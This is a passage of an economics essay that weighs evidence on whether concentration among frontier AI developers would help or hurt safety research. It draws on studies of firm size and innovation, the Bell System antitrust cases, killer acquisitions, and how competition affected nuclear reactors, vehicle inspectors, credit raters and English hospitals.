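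Frontier AI is also hard to place on the curve. Anthropic's loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue, so the formula gives it a competition score above 2, on a scale where 1 is supposed to mean perfect competition. The measure doesn't suit firms that are spending investors' money on future products.

### What changes as firms grow

Clancy and Dyèvre, in *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation*, review studies going back to the 1960s and find that research spending typically rises in proportion to sales. Ten firms with $1 billion in sales each would therefore spend about as much on research in total as one firm with $10 billion. If safety research followed this rule, concentration would not change total spending on it, though it would allow larger individual experiments. The rule may not hold for frontier developers, whose research budgets depend on investors as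 well as sales.

A 1982 study by Bound and colleagues, which Clancy and Dyèvre describe, found that firms with larger research budgets got fewer patents per research dollar. Akcigit and Kerr (2018), in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, matched patents to census records for 23,927 American firms and found that larger firms also got fewer patents per employee.

Part of that fall may come from the sample, which included only firms with at least one patent. It leaves out a five-person company that tried to invent something and failed, but includes one that got a single patent, which gives it 0.2 patents per employee. A company of 5,000 would need 1,000 patents to match that rate, and its failed projects still lower its average.

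Patent counts probably also have a bias in the opposite direction, missing more of what small firms invent because those firms are less likely to consider patents important. In an American survey of more than 40,000 firms, 69 per cent of those with sales above $1 billion rated patents as important, compared with 24 per cent of those with sales below $10 million. Clancy and Dyèvre also describe studies that counted new products in trade journals, or new financial services in the *Wall Street Journal*, instead of patents. These studies also found fewer innovations relative to size at larger firms, although large firms did better in some industries.

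The most detailed product data come from shop checkouts. *Patents to Products* (Argente, Baslandze and colleagues, 2023) used them to track consumer goods from about 35,000 firms between 2006 and 2015. A firm in the smallest fifth of its product category introduced one new product a year for every five it already sold, compared with one for every seven in the largest fifth. Many new products are trivial, so Argente and colleagues also weighted them by how much customers would pay for their new features. Clancy and Dyèvre read these data as showing that the rate of new products falls by about half from the smallest firms to the largest, and that the weighted rate falls by more than 80 per cent.

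Large firms held more patents, but those patents were less closely linked to new products. After a market leader filed for patents, its competitors tended to introduce fewer products. Argente and colleagues estimate that 84 per cent of patent filings by the largest firms protect a market without leading to a new product, compared with 62 per cent at the average firm. These shares come from an economic model because nobody can observe a firm's reason for filing a patent.

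Large firms also do more incremental innovation, which improves what they already sell, and less exploratory innovation, which opens a line of work new to them. One sign is how often a firm's patents cite its own earlier ones. Akcigit and Kerr looked at patents filed in 1995 and the recent patents they cited:

| Patents filed by the firm in 1995 | Citations to its own patents | Share expected by chance |
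|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2–5 | 17% | 3% |
| 6–10 | 22% | 4% |
| 11–20 | 23% | 4% |
| 21–100 | 27% | 4% |
| More than 100 | 31% | 6% |

A firm with many patents will cite itself more often even if it picks citations at random. To allow for this, Akcigit and Kerr replaced each citation with a random one from the same field and year, and repeated this 1,000 times. Chance explains very little of the pattern. In a 2008 survey, larger firms also spent a smaller share of their research budgets on business areas where they had no revenue yet, although the correlation was weak (−0.16).

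A large laboratory that behaved like these firms would mostly refine its own methods, which could limit the range of approaches in safety research. Other researchers might also find its results less useful. In Akcigit and Kerr's data, patents that drew mainly on a firm's own work received about 23 per cent fewer citations from other firms than the rest.

But the differences in breakthroughs are modest. About 10 per cent of an average firm's patents are among the most-cited tenth in their field, and that share is about one percentage point lower for a firm with 370 employees than for one with 17. Akcigit and Kerr also estimate that 55 per cent of the economic growth from innovation comes from established firms' exploratory work, 26 per cent from new firms and 20 per cent from improvements to existing products. Established firms come in all sizes, but these figures suggest that new ideas don't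 come mainly from start-ups.

### Better inventions or better sales

*Invention Value, Inventive Capability and the Large Firm Advantage* (Arora, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for why output per dollar falls with firm size that doesn't require large firms to be worse at research. In this explanation, every firm has the same list of possible projects, ranked from best to worst. A firm with more customers can make money from projects further down the list, so it carries out more of them. Its total output rises and its average quality falls, while its best project is as good as any other firm's. If large firms were better at inventing, average quality should rise with size.

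They tested this on 2,786 American manufacturers that were publicly listed between 1980 and 2015. They measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it, and its value to the firm by the jump in the share price when the patent was granted. By their estimate, when a firm doubles in size, the quality of its patents falls by about 2.7 per cent and their value rises by 5 to 16 per cent. They took these percentages directly from regression coefficients. Converting the coefficients exactly gives a rise in value of 4 to 12 per cent, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

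Large firms could still be better at inventing if some of their projects were exceptional but hard to see among many minor ones. To check this, Arora and colleagues compared only the best patents of firms that had similar numbers of patents in the same field. The top patents of the smallest quarter of firms averaged 7.3 citations, and those of the largest quarter averaged 6.1. They found no sign that large firms had better top ideas.

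The fall in average quality is small. Arora and colleagues find it clearly when they follow the same firm as it grows, but they find almost no relationship between size and quality in their regression comparing different firms. Even the "small" firms in their sample are public companies.

If safety research works the same way, a lower average matters little. A laboratory that runs its ten best safety projects and then thirty mediocre ones has a lower average than one that stops at ten, but it has done more for safety. The mediocre projects would be a problem only if they took people or computing power from better work elsewhere. Concentration would do more harm if all the firms chose from the same list of projects and the best ones weren't on it.

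### Findings in favour of large firms

Most firms in these samples are tiny compared with Google. The median firm in Akcigit and Kerr's data had about 70 employees. Serguey Braguinsky and colleagues looked instead at the 50 American firms with the highest sales each year. According to Maryland Smith's *Mega Firms are Big Innovators* (2023), a university summary of their working paper, they searched for patents that combined technologies nobody had combined before. The rate of new combinations declined for decades, then began to recover in the mid-2000s, and the largest firms played a big part in the recovery. New combinations from the largest firms also led to more follow-on patents by other firms than new combinations from venture-backed start-ups did.

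This seriously challenges the idea that giants only refine what they have. According to the summary, the change came from the rise of technology companies, which combined computing with other fields. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of being huge from the effect of being a technology company while computing was spreading everywhere. But the leading AI developers and their backers are mostly huge technology companies, so the distinction may not matter much for them.

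Patent and product counts may also understate what large firms achieve. *Reconciling the Firm Size and Innovation Puzzle* (Knott and Vieregger, 2020) addresses the conflict between large firms' heavy research spending and their apparently poor results. Process research, which improves how a firm makes things, is probably part of the answer. Akcigit and Kerr found that larger firms spend a larger share of their budgets on it. A cheaper way to run a factory need not lead to a new product, and a firm can keep it secret instead of patenting it. Much safety work inside AI companies, such as better internal tests or changes to training, is also process research, and judging laboratories only by their visible output would miss it.

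Bachmann and Kataishi (2025) also found, in *Firm Size and Innovative Performance*, that larger firms tend to innovate more. They combined 655 estimates from 95 studies, and about 77 per cent of the estimates were positive. The average partial correlation between size and innovation, which holds other measured factors constant, was about 0.13, so size accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained. The relationship was weaker among firms that already innovate, and weaker for new products and their sales than for research budgets and patents.

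These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the review concerns total innovation. A firm with ten times the staff of another and five times the inventions produces more in total but less per employee. The most common measure in the review, used for 38 per cent of the estimates, was whether a firm had innovated at all, a test that large firms pass easily.

### Spreading the cost of a fix

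Large firms keep spending on research in proportion to their sales, which seems odd if they get less from each research dollar. Wesley Cohen and Steven Klepper proposed an explanation in 1996, which Arora and colleagues build on. A research project costs the same however many customers a firm has, but its benefit grows with sales, so a project that would lose money at a small firm can be profitable at a large one. The argument assumes that firms profit from inventions mainly by using them in their own products, and that one invention won't quickly make a small firm large.

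Suppose a safety fix for a chatbot costs $10 million to develop and saves the company 2 cents per user through fewer complaints, refunds and cancelled subscriptions. (These numbers are invented.) The company would need more than 500 million users to profit from the fix. With a billion users, it would save $20 million and come out $10 million ahead, while with 50 million users it would save $1 million and lose $9 million.

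If the billion users were divided among 20 companies with 50 million each, the fix would still be worth $20 million in total, but no company would develop it alone. This is a good argument for concentration because it holds even if large firms have no better researchers or motives than small ones.

There is some causal evidence that a larger market leads to more research. In *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues studied French manufacturers whose export markets grew for reasons outside their control. The firms responded by patenting more, but all of the increase came from those that were already more productive.

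The 20 companies could also get the fix without merging. If they shared the cost, each would pay $500,000 and save $1 million. A specialist could also develop the fix and sell it to each of them for between $500,000 and $1 million. Arora and colleagues found that the link between a firm's size and the value of its patents was about 13 per cent weaker in industries where firms often trade patents. That suggests trade can replace some of the advantage of size, but far from all of it. If the developer publishes the fix for free, each company would rather wait for another to pay.

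Concentration can also reduce the saving per user. Suppose half of the 2 cents comes from keeping customers who would otherwise move to a safer rival. A monopolist's customers have no rival to move to, so the monopolist saves only 1 cent per user. With a billion users, that is $10 million, which just covers the cost. A merger that adds users may therefore strengthen or weaken the case for the fix, depending on how much of the benefit came from competition.

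The more serious limit is that the company counts only its own savings. Suppose another $10 million fix stops a model from helping fraudsters. For each user, it saves the company half a cent and prevents 10 cents of harm to other people, who may never have used the product. With a billion users, the fix prevents $100 million of harm to others but saves the company only $5 million, so the company loses $5 million. It would need two billion users to break even.

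Making the company legally responsible for a tenth of that harm would raise its saving to 1.5 cents per user, or $15 million, which is enough to justify the fix. A company with 50 million users would still refuse, even if it had to pay for all of the harm. In this example, size and liability work best together, and size alone does little for people who aren't customers.

### From patents to safety research

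The cost-spreading argument applies to AI safety better than the patent counts do, because it requires only a fixed cost and a benefit that grows with use. Patents mostly record what a firm hopes to sell or stop others from selling, whereas safety research often produces a published paper, a test or a decision to delay a release. A discovery that a new model is dangerous could be extremely useful to everyone but lower the company's share price, so it would look like a failure by Arora and colleagues' measure of value.

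Open publication could also change how much firms build on their own work. When a laboratory publishes a safety method, its rivals can use it without a licence, so they have less reason to keep to their own methods. But only a laboratory's own staff can fully study its unreleased models, which would lead it to build more on its own work. The patent data can't show which effect is stronger. They also leave out universities, non-profit groups and government institutes, which can study questions with no commercial value.

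Nearly all the evidence on firm size is correlational, and one alternative explanation is particularly plausible. Firms often grow because they started with an unusually good idea, so their later ideas will tend to look worse even if size has no effect on research. Akcigit and Kerr found that patents from a firm's first two years received about 1.2 more outside citations than the same firm's later patents. To separate the effect of size from this pattern, researchers need cases where a firm's size or competition changed for reasons unrelated to its ideas, such as when a court breaks up a monopoly.

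## Natural experiments with breakups, forced licensing and mergers

When a court breaks up a company or makes it share its patents, the order is a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some firms and not others. To measure its effect, researchers need a control group of firms, patents or fields of technology that the order didn't affect and that had followed similar trends beforehand. Suppose yearly patents rise from 100 to 130 in the fields that a breakup affects, and from 100 to 110 in similar fields that it doesn't. The estimated effect is 20 patents, because the other 10 would probably have come anyway. This assumes that both groups would have gained the same number of patents without the breakup. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years.

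Mergers give weaker evidence, because companies choose when to merge and whom to buy. A firm may buy another because its own research is already declining, and that decline, rather than the merger, could explain why it later invents less.

### Bell Labs under the monopoly

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone network through a group of companies called the Bell System. Its local telephone companies bought their equipment from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which relied on research by Bell Laboratories. In 1950 Bell Labs had 6,000 staff, a third of them scientists and engineers. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), that third made up 1 per cent of all scientists and engineers in the United States.

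Bell's position made long-term research easy to fund. Regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs and earn a set return on its investments, so speculative projects did not leave it vulnerable to a cheaper rival. It was also so large that almost any discovery about materials, electricity or sound might help some part of its business. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954.

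Bell was less good at using its inventions. An official investigation in 1934 found that it owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used fewer than half of them. That year, Clarence Hickman, a Bell Labs engineer, developed an answering machine. AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that people would make fewer calls if they might be recorded. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) gives this as an example of Arrow's replacement effect.

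### The 1956 decree

In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the split. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The company stayed intact but had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents, 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force, free of charge. It could still charge reasonable royalties on new patents, but the decree barred it from any business other than telecommunications.

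The decree left the telephone monopoly alone, so it helps show what sharing does when market structure stays the same. Watzinger and colleagues matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical class that had the same number of citations before 1949. They counted how often other companies' later patents cited each group. Inventors had to cite a Bell patent they built on even when they could use it for free, so citations are a rough record of who used Bell's work.

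Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954, the year Bell offered to license its patents as part of a settlement. From 1955 to 1960, citations to Bell's patents were 17 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. That is only about one extra citation per patent every 50 years, but about 940 in total over the six years if the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents.

Small, young companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70 per cent of the increase. Their citations to Bell's patents rose by 32 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 per cent of sales and preferred partners who could offer patents in return, which small firms rarely could. Four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, already had agreements with Bell and gained nothing from the decree. Their citations did not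 rise, so a general boom in Bell's fields probably does not explain the increase.

Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the government had wanted to open up. Anyone could now use Bell's patents to make a telephone, but Bell's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. The journal version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also finds a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

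Bell Labs grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, even though Bell had to license patents for free. Bell built on its own patents less than before, but the drop was less than a third of the increase among other companies. It also moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business it was still allowed to be in, so the decree probably narrowed the range of Bell's research and widened that of other companies. But regulation protected Bell's income, and the free licences covered only old patents. A company that expected to give away every future invention might cut its research much more.

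The benefit of opening up patents also varies by field. Watzinger and colleagues cite one study in which later work rose by 50 per cent after courts struck down patents and another that found no effect for gene patents.

### The 1984 breakup

The government sued Bell again in 1974 over much the same conduct. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to a breakup, and two years later its local networks became seven independent companies. They had to connect all long-distance carriers on equal terms and could buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of the local companies' purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986.

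Watzinger and Schnitzer compared 232 narrow technology fields where Bell had been active with related fields where it had not. From 1982 to 1990, patenting by American inventors in Bell's fields was 19 per cent higher than expected from the trend in the related fields, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 31 per cent. The increase came from companies outside the Bell System, and firms that already held patents accounted for 63 per cent of it.

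New rules on data services and software patents arrived at about the same time, but the increase is still 16 per cent when Watzinger and Schnitzer leave out patents in both areas. Research spending at other telecommunications companies also rose, from about 4 to 6 per cent of sales, so they were not just filing more patents.

Inventors also seem to have tried a wider range of approaches. The patent office sorts inventions into very fine categories, and the number of categories with at least one new patent in a year grew by 7 per cent relative to the control fields. Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that Bell Labs had been trying too few approaches, even though it was one of the best industrial laboratories in the world. This directly supports the worry that a dominant laboratory narrows its field, but it is not conclusive, because with 19 per cent more patents, some would land in new categories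 by chance. Comparing the patents' wording avoids that problem. By that measure, new patents became about 5 per cent less similar to earlier ones, but the result is not statistically significant.

One breakup could be a fluke, so Watzinger and Schnitzer also looked at Standard Oil, which a court split into 34 companies in 1911. Patenting in oil-related fields then rose by about 15 per cent relative to other fields. Because early patent records often lack company names, Watzinger and Schnitzer identified oil-related fields from patents filed between 1931 and 1940. Fields that grew quickly after the breakup were more likely to include an oil patent by then, and so be counted as oil-related, which could exaggerate the effect.

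At the time of the Bell breakup, the *New York Times* warned that Bell Labs might lose research money and turn towards short-term products. No other company was much like Bell, which makes this hard to test, so Watzinger and Schnitzer built a comparison company from a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric whose past patenting matched Bell's. Compared with this mix, Bell and its successors filed 107 fewer patents a year, a fall of 24 per cent. But using a similar method, they found that the number of Bell patents among the most-cited tenth in their field rose by about 16 a year, or 37 per cent.

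Basic research continued too. In 1989 *Fortune* magazine reported that AT&T still spent about a tenth of the laboratories' budget on it. Work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 led to four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest prize in computing, including Yann LeCun's for research on neural networks. These prizes are weak evidence of the breakup's effect, because scientists hired before it did much of the work. The study's data also end in 1990, six years before AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs as part of Lucent, an equipment maker, so the study can't show how long basic research lasted without a telephone monopoly to fund it.

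### Buying a rival's research

A dominant company can also limit competing research by buying it. In 2013 the drug company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug that treats infantile spasms. It bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) tries to find out how common such deals are.

Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, before and after any acquisition. They counted an acquisition as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition in the same way. Overlapping projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue than other acquired projects. The drop came mainly where the buyer faced few competing drugs or had years left on its own patent, and so had the most to lose from a new rival. They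 estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their data, or about 46 to 63 a year, were made to end a competing project.

The main criticism is that nobody can observe a buyer's motive. A company might end a project because it was failing, or because it wanted the scientists for something else. Cunningham and colleagues found no sign that overlapping projects were already slowing down before the purchase. Only 22 per cent of the inventors joined the buyer, and they did not become more productive there. Overlapping deals were also unusually common just below the price at which American companies must notify the competition authorities. These findings make it likely that some buyers deliberately shut down competing projects. But a company with a similar drug may be better than an outsider at recognising a project that won't work, and some of the abandoned drugs may have been duplicates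 that patients didn't need.

Even acquisitions meant to shut down a start-up's project have an uncertain overall effect. The hope of selling to a large company encourages people to found start-ups, so banning these acquisitions could reduce the number of new projects. A ban could also change which projects people start, because founders who hope for a buyout have a reason to work on something that threatens an established product.

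Mergers between established drug companies seem to reduce research more broadly. In *How mergers affect innovation*, Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019) compared merging firms in Europe and their rivals with similar firms unaffected by mergers. Patenting and research spending fell substantially among both the merging firms and their rivals. A later review, *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023), put the fall in patenting within four years at more than 40 per cent for merged firms and 25 per cent for their rivals. The fall came from fields in which the merging firms had overlapped. If AI companies behaved similarly, two laboratories with similar safety programmes would probably do less safety research after merging than they had done separately.

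The fall among rivals is surprising, since one might expect them to fill the gap. Haucap and colleagues argue that firms in research-heavy industries innovate largely to take customers from competitors, so a merger that reduces competition for those customers gives every firm less reason to innovate.

Not all industries follow this pattern. Haucap and Stiebale describe a study of hard disk makers in which some measures of innovation rose at some firms after the industry shrank from five companies to three. Studies that include mergers between firms in different industries also often find gains in innovation. Haucap and Stiebale still conclude that mergers between competitors usually reduce innovation, especially in concentrated industries that do a lot of research. They know of no study that measures whether such mergers make research less original, the question that matters most for the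 variety of approaches in AI safety research.

Their review also contains some evidence for the other side. Bryan and colleagues studied drug research during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that competition pushed firms towards less promising projects that they could finish sooner. Safety research would suffer if competing AI companies did the same, because quick fixes would displace work on problems that take years to solve.

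For AI, less innovation after a merger could be an advantage, because in the race models slower progress on capability leaves more time for safety research. If a merger slowed both capability progress and safety research, the net effect would be unclear, and patent counts can't separate the two.

### Why large firms gave up publishing science

Bell Labs, like the famous corporate laboratories of DuPont, IBM and Xerox, published a lot of science. Many companies later withdrew from this kind of work. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), counted 452,297 scientific articles by employees of 4,068 listed American companies between 1980 and 2006, and found that corporate publishing declined in many industries. This was partly because newer companies published little, but firms with established research programmes also cut back. The decline was clearest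 in high-quality papers.

No single event caused this in some firms and not others, so any explanation has to rely on indirect evidence. Companies may have become more secretive, or science may have become less useful for inventing things. Large firms may have found it cheaper to buy ideas from universities and start-ups, especially after a 1980 law encouraged universities to patent their discoveries. Firms may also have found it harder to profit from research as they narrowed their product ranges and faced more competition. For example, Xerox's laboratory invented the graphical user interface, but Apple and Microsoft made the money from it.

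Patents kept drawing on science as much as before, and the science they used was no older, which counts against the idea that science had become less useful. But investors and acquirers valued a firm's scientific work less than they once had, while they valued its patents as much as before. Arora and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that research still benefited society but earned less for the firm that paid for it, though they can't rule out secrecy or higher costs. An earlier version of their paper, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), links the decline to globalisation and narrower firms rather than to a change in publishing habits.

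This partly supports the case for concentration. A company with many products and little competition has more ways to profit from open-ended research. But many of the firms that cut back were very large, so size was not enough without a protected income like Bell's. OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard and depend on investors, which makes them more like the firms that cut back than like Bell. Google, with its profits from search advertising, is more like Bell.

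### Paying for research and letting others use it

Bell's history suggests separating the question of who can afford research from the question of who may use it, which debates about concentration often treat together. Monopoly profits paid for the transistor, but many of the wider benefits came when other companies could use it on easy terms. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said that the 1949 lawsuit and Bell's liberal licensing allowed the independent American chip industry to start. The 1956 decree opened up the patents without taking away the laboratory's income.

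Something similar has happened in AI without a court order. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI and others built on it.

In safety research, publishing a method is the nearest equivalent to a free patent licence. Sharing software for testing models or studying their internal computations makes the method easier to use. Access to the models themselves is more like a connection to the telephone network. The 1956 decree failed in telecommunications, which suggests that methods and tools won't be enough without that access. A researcher who knows the latest interpretability technique but can't look inside the newest models is like a telephone maker with free patents and no customers. Open-weight models help, but they are some months behind the frontier.

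The 1984 breakup separated Bell's local telephone networks, which every competitor needed, from the businesses that competed to use them. Applying the same idea to AI would mean separating cloud computing from model development, for instance by making Google's cloud business independent of its AI laboratory. Splitting OpenAI into several smaller laboratories would be a different kind of breakup, and the Bell case offers little evidence about its effects. Watzinger and Schnitzer leave open whether today's technology companies control anything comparable to the local telephone lines.

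Forced licensing would also work less well in AI than it did for Bell. Patents describe inventions publicly, so the decree only had to remove a legal barrier. AI developers rely more on secrecy and the cost of computing to keep competitors out, and free patent licenses would change neither. Bell's licensees also had products to sell, but someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a chatbot often doesn't, so opening up the models might attract few new safety researchers unless someone paid them.

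A larger difference is that the Bell studies count every additional invention as a gain. Letting more companies use the transistor mainly led to more radios, hearing aids and computers, but letting more companies build frontier AI might also lead to more intense racing between developers and more places where something could go wrong. A developer that releases a model's trained parameters can't take them back, and users can remove the safeguards.

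Sharing only safety research would avoid some of this risk, but safety methods can also make models more capable or easier to sell. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly to make the systems safer. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Giving selected outside researchers access to a model carries less of this risk, because they can test it without receiving the means to build another.

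## Safety records in other industries with more or fewer competitors

Competition can change how carefully firms work as well as what they invent. Frontier AI is too new to show this, so the best evidence comes from older industries where competition changed and researchers could measure accidents, deaths or false reports. More competition probably made English hospitals safer, but it made vehicle inspectors in New York and Chile less honest.

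### Nuclear reactors under new owners

Until the end of 1998, regulated utilities owned every nuclear power reactor in the United States, and few owned more than one or two. Regulators set electricity prices so that each utility recovered its costs and earned a return on its investment, however well its reactors ran. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which had to earn their revenue by selling power at market prices. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) reports that the three largest companies ended up with a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

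Some policymakers feared that the new owners of nuclear reactors would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that utilities kept, before and after the sales. Fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, workers' radiation exposure, and unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, even though the sold reactors were running more of the time. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

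The likely reason is that accidents became expensive for the owner. A reactor costs a lot to build and little to run, so nearly all the revenue from an extra hour of operation is profit, about $120,000 for a typical plant with two reactors. Unlike a regulated utility, an independent company could not pass the cost of a long shutdown on to its customers.

The evidence for an improvement is weaker than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. The safer conclusion is that the sales did not make ordinary incidents noticeably more common. Nobody could measure the risk of a catastrophe, which Hausman (2014), in a summary for the London School of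 Economics, calls the most important risk.

The sales simultaneously changed who owned the reactors, how the owners earned their money, and how many other reactors the same company ran, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of concentration. Davis and Wolfram's 2011 draft partly isolates the effect of scale, because some utilities merged without selling their reactors to independent companies. A sale raised a reactor's output by about 10 percentage points of its design capacity. Each additional reactor under the same operator added about half a point, though this effect was not statistically significant in the main comparison. The average reactor's operator gained only three or four other reactors, so scale would account for less than 2 of the 10 points.

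These figures measure output, and nobody has broken down safety in the same way. The effects of ownership and deregulation are even harder to separate, because nearly all the reactors in deregulated states changed owners and very few did elsewhere. The American record therefore shows that large operators under commercial pressure can run reactors about as safely as small protected ones, but it gives little reason to think that being large made them safer.

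Hausman's explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, since otherwise an owner might keep a faulty reactor running. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that American plants far from the regulator's regional offices tended to get less experienced inspectors. Doubling an inspector's experience raised the staff's scores in emergency training by only 0.3 percentage points. National differences are larger. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) found that American reactors run more reliably than those in other rich countries, even ones that reformed their electricity markets earlier, so competition can't fully explain American reactors' reliability.

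### Inspectors who compete for customers

In New York, private garages test cars for emissions at a price set by the state, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but they can compete by being lenient, since drivers usually want their cars to pass even if they pollute too much. A driver whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, and the garage has good reason to keep that customer because repair work is worth far more than the test.

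*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by just under 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93 per cent. By the paper's calculation, about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

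Bennett and colleagues have good evidence that the effect isn't explained by cars being in better condition in neighbourhoods where garages cluster. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities, did not become more lenient when they had more garages nearby. The effect was also about 0.25 points for cars built before 2001, whose results mechanics could fake more easily, and close to zero for newer ones.

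New garages reacted to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones did. With no rival nearby, a new garage passed about one percentage point fewer cars than an established one. By these estimates, new garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had five or more rivals nearby.

An effect of 0.1 points per rival is tiny, but New York already had many garages. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government decides how many companies may test cars in each area. About half of the areas had only one company, and between 2013 and 2024 the government let new competitors into 13 areas. The paper uses more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare results at the existing stations before and after a rival arrived.

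The share of cars passing the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The share passing the emissions test alone rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so stations turned away only half as many polluting cars. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new station opened, which suggests that companies were building a reputation for easy passes. Most of the increase came when a monopoly ended. Further competitors added only slightly to it, which would explain why the effect in New York was so small.

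Air pollution rose by about 20 per cent in areas where a competitor entered, although Barahona and colleagues found no effect on road accidents. The pollution figure may be too high because the government mostly added competitors where the number of vehicles was growing, and more vehicles would also have made the air dirtier. The change in pass rates is more convincing because it comes from the same vehicles and companies over time.

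Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research, based on measurements of cars' real emissions, that linked fiercer competition between models to more cheating by carmakers. But a few large firms can also lower standards together. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of their tanks of diesel exhaust-cleaning fluid because customers wanted the boot space, and the smaller tanks led to more pollution.

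### A third credit rating agency

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating and wants a high one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business for decades, and politicians and regulators often called for more competition. Competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, grew.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings of corporate bonds went up and became less informative. The ratings matched the interest rates that investors demanded less closely and predicted defaults less accurately.

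Fitch's growth across industries wasn't random, so the conditions that helped it grow may also have raised ratings. Becker and Milbourn say only that the decline in ratings quality coincided with Fitch's growth. Still, the result fits the incentives, because investors, who should demand accuracy, often don't want the bonds they already hold downgraded. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends".

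### Hospitals with fixed prices

Hospital patients have much better reasons to want good work than drivers or bond issuers do. In 2006 the English National Health Service began letting patients choose between several hospitals for planned treatment. The government set a price for each treatment and paid it to the hospital the patient chose, so hospitals could earn more by attracting patients but could not compete on price.

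*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper and colleagues, 2011) and *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared places where patients had many hospitals nearby with places where they had few, before and after this reform. Both used deaths after a heart attack as their main measure of quality. Ambulances usually take these patients to the nearest suitable hospital, so a hospital can't improve its figures by attracting healthier people. Both papers found that death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition. *Death by Market Power* also found shorter hospital stays and no increase in costs.

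Pollock and colleagues objected in *The Lancet* in 2011 that people having heart attacks don't choose their hospital, so patient choice could hardly have saved them. They also argued that other changes in the health service could explain the pattern. Hospitals with many neighbours are mostly in cities, so any improvement in heart care that reached cities first would look like an effect of competition.

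The researchers replied that heart attack deaths reflect how well a whole hospital works, and that a hospital competing for hip operations might improve its management generally. *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom et al., 2015) later found that English hospitals with more competitors were better managed. This finding makes the researchers' explanation plausible but doesn't rule out the critics' alternatives.

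Competition had the opposite effect in the same health service in the 1990s, when hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought their services. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that competition shortened waiting times but raised death rates from heart attacks. Buyers could see prices and waiting times, but death rates were not public. Hospitals seem to have improved the measures buyers could see at the expense of heart attack survival.

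### Who pays the inspector

Inspectors may be lenient because they have many rivals, or because the people they inspect choose and pay them. A trial in Gujarat, India, changed how inspectors were chosen and paid but not how many competed. Factories there that might pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, often less than the measurements would have cost.

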